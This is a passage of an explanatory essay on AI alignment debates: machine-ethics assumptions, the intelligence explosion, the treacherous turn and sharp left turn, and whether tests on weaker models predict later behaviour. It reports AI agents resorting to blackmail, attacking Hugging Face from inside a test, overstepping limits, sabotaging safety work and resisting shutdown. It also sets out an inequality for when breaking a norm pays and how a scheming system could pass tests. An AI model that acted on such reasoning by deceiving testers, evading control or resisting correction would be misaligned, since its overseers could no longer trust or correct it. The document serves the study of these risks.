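This worry is older than today's language models. Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton (2009), in *Machine Ethics and Superintelligence*, identified four assumptions behind much of machine ethics:

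- People design moral machines, and the machines can't alter their own design.
- People will be more powerful than the machines, so they can give them incentives to cooperate.
- People can test the machines in conditions much like those in which they will work.
- People will develop the machines gradually, with plenty of opportunity to supervise them.

All four hold for a robot like Nao. Shulman and his co-authors, then visiting fellows at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), accepted that the four describe the near future well. But they thought each could fail for a superintelligence, a system that vastly outperforms the best human minds in practically every field.

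### Machines that help to build machines

A machine that can rewrite itself might change its morals, so Shulman and colleagues wanted its goals to be reflectively consistent, meaning that the machine would not choose to replace them. Suppose a care robot's only goal is to get people to take their pills, and separate code forbids it from pressuring anyone who refuses. The robot would achieve its goal more often without that code, so it has a reason to delete it. If respecting refusals were part of the goal, deleting that part would lead to worse results by the robot's current goal.

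Reflective consistency has a drawback, because a robot with a reason not to change its own goals also has a reason to stop its makers from changing them. If the designers had scored refusals wrongly, they would need a robot that leaves its goals alone but lets the designers change them.

Some argue that development may stop being gradual because people can copy software. One machine able to do AI research could soon become billions, given enough hardware. Each advance would make these machines more intelligent, which would speed up the next advance. I. J. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" in 1965. People might have little time to supervise the process, and the resulting system would be free to act on whatever goals it had.

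Both assumptions are weaker in 2026 than they were in 2009. A language model doesn't normally rewrite itself while people are using it, but models now research how to train other models. In Anthropic's weak-to-strong experiment, AI agents did much better than two human researchers, and in less time. When Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early Claude Opus 4.8, it tried new solutions so quickly that a human supervisor would have had little more than an hour to check each one.

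These results come from the developer and cover only tasks for which people had set up a score in advance. In a system card (a safety report on a model) from September 2026, Anthropic reported no sustained twofold acceleration attributable to AI. AI could still work very fast on particular tasks. If AI does half of a project 100 times faster and people do the rest at their old speed, the project takes 0.5 + 0.5/100 = 0.505 of the original time, which is slightly less than twice as fast.

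Anthropic's finding is good evidence that no intelligence explosion was under way there in September, but much weaker evidence about later years. If AI in this example also did the other half of the work at the same speed, the project would go 100 times as fast instead of twice as fast.

### Incentives and realistic tests

While people are stronger than a machine, even one with bad goals may have good reason to behave. Suppose it gains G by breaking a norm successfully, loses L if people stop it, and gets C by behaving well. If p is the probability that people stop it, breaking the norm pays only when

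(1 − p)G − pL > C

If G and L are both 10 and C is 2, breaking the norm benefits the machine only when p is below 0.4. A machine that people would stop half the time therefore has reason to follow the norm, but the same machine with the same goals has reason to break it once it is capable enough that people would stop it only a third of the time. Shulman and colleagues concluded that a very powerful machine would have to want what humanity wants for its own sake.

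Developers can still switch off or shelve their models. But OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from inside a test, so developers' control is already incomplete.

The inequality also shows why a test might not resemble later use, because p can fall as a system becomes more capable. Shulman and colleagues took a broader version of this point from a 2008 chapter by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a MIRI researcher. As a system advances, its knowledge, environment, capabilities and incentives change, so motives that once led to harmless behaviour may lead to catastrophe.

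This assumption has fared worst of the four in practice. Customers can put a model in a scaffold its developer has never seen, and models sometimes recognise that they are being tested. But training on ethical advice did reduce blackmail in a very different task. Tests can therefore be informative without closely resembling later use, but developers need some reason to think that the differences don't matter.

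### Explicit values and the Golem Genie

Shulman and colleagues' remedy uses a distinction drawn by Gary Drescher. A *situation-action machine* has rules that specify what to do in response to particular stimuli. A *choice machine* has a utility function U, which assigns a number to each possible outcome, and it picks the action with the highest expected utility:

expected utility of an action = Σ P(outcome | action) × U(outcome)

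The care robot that stops only when it hears "no" is a situation-action machine. A choice machine that valued a patient's freedom to decide could work out that pressuring her would override that freedom, even if she refused in a way nobody had programmed it to recognise. Winfield's rescuing robots were close to simple choice machines because they scored predicted outcomes.

Shulman and colleagues concluded that very capable systems should be close to pure choice machines, with values that fully reflect humanity's. They were right that fixed responses are unreliable in new situations. But a choice machine's flexibility makes mistakes in its utility function, U, more dangerous. If the designers leave out something people care about, the machine will sacrifice any amount of it for a tiny gain in something they included.

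Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, agree that goals must be explicit, but argue that no familiar moral theory is safe to use. They imagine a "Golem Genie" that has enormous power and, like the golem of Jewish folklore, follows instructions literally. It will enforce one set of moral principles throughout the universe. The table shows what they think such an optimiser might do.

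| Goal | Possible result |
|---|---|
| Maximise pleasure | It fills its surroundings with tiny digital minds, each repeating one intensely pleasant experience |
| Maximise human pleasure | It alters people's brains so that lying still gives them as much pleasure as possible |
| Minimise human suffering | It kills everyone painlessly |
| Satisfy human desires | It rewires people to want nothing except to lie on the ground |

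Rewiring people might be easier than satisfying the desires they have now, because those desires are inconsistent and one person's often conflict with another's.

Muehlhauser and Helm don't think rules would help. A powerful optimiser would look for ways around any rules that weren't part of its goals. Rules built into its goals would depend on words like "harm", which are very hard to define. Learning from cases isn't safe either, because the system might pick up a coincidental pattern in the examples and then create circumstances unlike any of them.

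They admit they can't show that every theory would fail. They don't examine virtue theories, for example, or Ross's prima facie duties, which the Andersons used. A clause against killing could rule out the painless massacre, though the system might then prevent suffering in some other appalling way. Their examples also assume that the system pushes one goal as far as it can.

The literal-minded genie now seems less realistic, because current language models can explain that someone who asks for less suffering doesn't want everybody dead. But a system can understand what people mean and still not act on it, just as some models recognised that they were choosing blackmail and did it anyway.

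Muehlhauser and Helm themselves suggest using the values people would have if they knew more and had the desires they wish they had. Yudkowsky's version of this idea is called coherent extrapolated volition. Muehlhauser and Helm list many open questions, including whose values to use and whether different people's values would converge. The kidney surveys suggest that even identifying people's current values is difficult, since many people gave different answers to the same question a few days apart.

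### What kind of machine is a language model?

Drescher's two types are extremes, and Shulman and colleagues allowed for agents between them whose goals are partly explicit. Trained language models seem to fall in between, but they can behave like either type.

Tennant and colleagues rewarded a model for the total points scored in a game, but it kept cooperating even when this lowered the total. It had learned something like a fixed response, although its reward was based on outcomes. The agents in the fictional office look more like choice machines, because they used blackmail, which nobody had asked for, to protect a goal in their instructions. Training a model on a constitution doesn't turn the constitution into its utility function, since the trading-ship model could recite its charter while choosing profit.

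The philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks that safe systems don't need perfect values over outcomes. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, he argues for systems that follow instructions and firmly reject certain kinds of action. Such a system checks whether its next action involves lying, rather than trying to minimise its total number of lies, so it would refuse to lie now even if this led it to tell five lies later. It could still pursue a long-term result if instructed to, without otherwise caring about that result.

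If this works, designers don't have to capture everything people value, because the system isn't reshaping the world to fit its own values. But Carlsmith accepts that a determined system may respond to a prohibition by taking the closest harmful option that is still allowed. For example, a care agent forbidden to pressure a patient might persuade her daughter to do it.

An agent that cares only about whether its present act is a lie may not object to being changed so that it lies later. This would help its makers correct it, but it would also help the hackers Vanderelst and Winfield worried about.

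### One chance to get it right

Cotra hoped that researchers would meet serious problems while models were still too weak to cause a catastrophe. The pessimistic reply can be set out in steps:

1. Developers will at some point build a system that could prevent people from correcting it, and could kill them if it tried.
2. Unless its aims are right, it will have reason to do so and will succeed. Nobody could then learn from the mistake, so the system has to be safe the first time.
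3. No earlier test gives a system a real opportunity of this kind.
4. Either the opportunity itself or the extra capability behind it could change how a system behaves.
5. Nobody has a theory good enough to predict that change from earlier tests.
6. So success in earlier tests doesn't justify building the system.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also of MIRI, defend this argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and in an online supplement, *A Closer Look at Before and After*. They compare testing a weak AI to making a colleague the mock dictator of a town whose residents can still beat him up and refuse him the real job. His good behaviour there is little evidence of whether he would use an army to intimidate parliament.

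Researchers could test a weaker AI by making it believe it had a chance to take over. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this tests only an AI that is easy enough to fool, and that being told about a weapon differs from building one and understanding it in detail. They point out that Newton's physics passed a huge number of tests but would fail for a spacecraft travelling near the speed of light. The advance warnings were small anomalies, such as a discrepancy in Mercury's orbit.

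Newton's physics shows that a well-tested theory can fail in new conditions, but it doesn't show that such theories usually fail. The same physics worked for journeys to the Moon. The pessimists therefore need a reason to expect failure in this case, and they have offered two.

Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* describes a "treacherous turn", in which an AI with bad goals cooperates while it is weak, because people would otherwise change it or shut it down, and stops cooperating when it is strong enough to win. Its goals needn't change, since it responds to the same incentives as the machine in the inequality above.

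The other reason is the "sharp left turn" that Soares describes in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). He predicts that a system will at some point become good at tasks far beyond its training, but that its good behaviour will not extend equally far. He argues that many kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to think accurately, but nothing comparable directs a system's goals towards what people want. He compares this to human evolution, in which natural selection favoured people who had more descendants, but people still invented condoms after they became intelligent enough to understand this.

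Soares imagines a company that trains its systems on moral dilemmas. The systems learn to answer these as well as they answer other questions, and to accept being switched off, so the company decides that alignment is easy. After a leap in capability, the systems start to resist shutdown.

The system in Bostrom's treacherous turn pretends all along, but the one in Soares's sharp left turn need not have been hiding anything before its leap in capability. Better methods of detecting deception might therefore catch a treacherous turn in advance but miss a sharp left turn, because there may be no deception to detect.

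The comparison with evolution is weaker than it looks. Carlsmith points out that natural selection couldn't direct people's motives towards having descendants in the abstract, because early humans had no such concept. But language models learn concepts like honesty and helpfulness early in training, so developers can try to direct the models' motives towards them. *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* contrasts Soares's claim that capabilities generalise farther than alignment with the opposite claim, and attributes the disagreement partly to different assumptions about how much autonomy or supervision an AI will have.

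### Learning before the critical attempt

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano accepts more of this argument than many critics do. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he agrees that AI could take power abruptly and that people must get alignment right on the first critical attempt. But he thinks Yudkowsky often conflates the second claim with a different one, that people can't learn anything about alignment from experiments before that attempt.

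Christiano expects researchers to learn a lot from trial and error. They already have simplified models of alignment failures to study, and they can investigate whether an AI would deliberately appear more aligned than it is. He also argues that developers can keep training a system and correcting its behaviour as its intelligence gradually increases, so they don't need to rely on a lesson holding across one enormous jump in intelligence. By the time AI can double the pace of AI research, he thinks, it could also greatly accelerate alignment research.

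Christiano therefore mainly disputes the claim that nobody can predict enough from earlier tests. However, he states most of his disagreements without arguing for them. Tests are also useful only if developers wait for the results, and Christiano worries that they may not. Companies can probably build valuable products without solving alignment, so ordinary commercial failures won't force them to solve it in time.

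### Many small steps

Other critics question whether the decisive opportunity will be so different from what came before. In the discussion of *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, an alignment researcher replaces the single mock dictator with a long series of increasingly capable ones, who become mayors, then govern provinces, and only later run a country. If they were inclined to seize power, he expects increasingly large failures along the way. There would be no warning only if every generation hid its intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at other tasks. An early system would also have to care enough about its successors' success to wait for them.

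The pessimists answer that "continuous motion between those points does not change the need to generalize across them." Even if each system is only slightly stronger than the last, one will be the first that could win. Another participant notes that developers may fix every failure they can see and still miss the critical one.

Gradual progress doesn't remove the final step, but it makes that step smaller, which should make earlier results more informative. Someone in the same discussion observes that a machine built in America usually works in Australia. A new setting matters only if it differs in a way that affects the machine. A real chance of taking over plausibly does affect an agent that wants power. It should matter much less to an agent that doesn't, but testers may not know which kind they have.

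Carlsmith disputes the claim that imperfect aims would lead to a takeover. He distinguishes how much an AI wants power from how content it is without power, how averse it is to harmful methods and how much it fears failure. A slight desire for power needn't outweigh the other three. He thinks this argument is most reassuring for systems of intermediate ability, which would have few easy ways to take over. It is less reassuring for a superintelligence, and he agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that relying on such a system's restraint would be extremely dangerous.

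### Reproducing the failures in weaker systems

Researchers can try to produce a failure on purpose in a system too weak to do much damage, then study the cause and test remedies. Those who take this approach argue that they can learn about the relevant failures from a model that has no real chance to take over, since such a model can still learn the wrong goal or deceive its testers.

Several experiments support the case for testing on weak systems. In the coin game, an agent kept its skills while pursuing the wrong goal, a small version of what Soares fears. Models that learned to cheat on training tasks also began to sabotage safety work. In both cases, researchers could change the training and see whether the fault went away.

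Weaker systems don't reproduce every failure of stronger ones. Training on insecure code hardly changed some small models, so a laboratory that worked only with those would have had no failure to study. Even when a weaker system does reproduce a failure, a remedy that works on it may not work on the stronger system. Researchers who train a model to deceive and then find a way to stop it have learned how to remove deception that they put there. Deception that a stronger model developed for its own purposes might be harder to find.

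### What would change anyone's mind

Passing a test should reassure people only to the extent that a dangerous system would have failed it. In terms of odds,

odds of danger after a pass = odds before × P(pass | dangerous) / P(pass | safe)

Suppose safe systems always pass a test, while dangerous ones pass 70% of the time. One pass multiplies the odds that a system is dangerous by 0.7, and ten independent passes multiply them by about 0.03. But if a system that can fool one test can fool all ten, ten passes still multiply the odds by only 0.7. The treacherous turn is the extreme case, where dangerous systems always pass, so good behaviour doesn't change the odds. Testers would then need different evidence, such as a reliable reading of a system's intentions from its internal activity.

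Soares says in advance that good answers to moral questions are not much evidence either way. A technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, and systems that reached certain levels of capability without a sharp left turn might too, though he can't specify the levels. He concedes that sceptics will probably stay unconvinced until it is too late. In an exchange with Christiano on Arbital, Yudkowsky was similarly nervous about making their disagreement "testable before the mission-critical stage", because simple systems might not show the problem.

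Carlsmith argues that anyone who treats an AI's strange behaviour in a new situation as evidence that alignment is hard should also treat good behaviour in new situations as evidence that it is easier. This argument is fair when the system had an opportunity to misbehave and no obvious reason to hide. It is much weaker for tests that a scheming system would try to pass.

Even so, each premise in dispute has observable consequences.

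| Disputed premise | Evidence against the premise | Evidence for the premise |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier tests can't predict later behaviour | Researchers correctly forecast how a remedy will work on several new generations of models | Remedies that worked for several generations suddenly fail |
| A real chance to take over makes a decisive difference | Harmful power-seeking appears early and grows gradually | Internal evidence shows that a well-behaved model was waiting for a better opportunity |
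| Weaker systems can't show the relevant failures | Failures produced in small models closely match those found later in large ones | Large models fail in ways that no small model did |
| Imperfect aims lead to a takeover attempt | Agents refuse real opportunities to gain power, even when power would help with their task | Agents obey each prohibition but keep finding other ways to gain power |

The events of 2026 fit the gradual view fairly well so far. The agents that attacked Hugging Face acted before they could win, and GPT-6.1 Astra overstepped its limits in tests where OpenAI could see it. Both failures were visible and fell well short of a catastrophe. But pessimists can reply that badly behaved agents get caught when they are careless, and that a more capable agent would be more careful.

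One participant in the *non-review* discussion would be more optimistic if models scored close to zero on tests of bad behaviour that are already within their abilities. Another warns that developers who aim for zero may mistake a falling failure rate for progress on the underlying problem, just as Claude Sonnet 4.5's near-zero blackmail rate was a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere. Before testing a new model, a developer could publish how often it expects the model to break each norm, including in situations no earlier model has faced. Such forecasts would be harder to meet by accident than a target of zero. A run of accurate ones would support Christiano's view that people can learn in advance, though the pessimists would still ask why the next forecast should hold for a system that could stop anyone from checking it.
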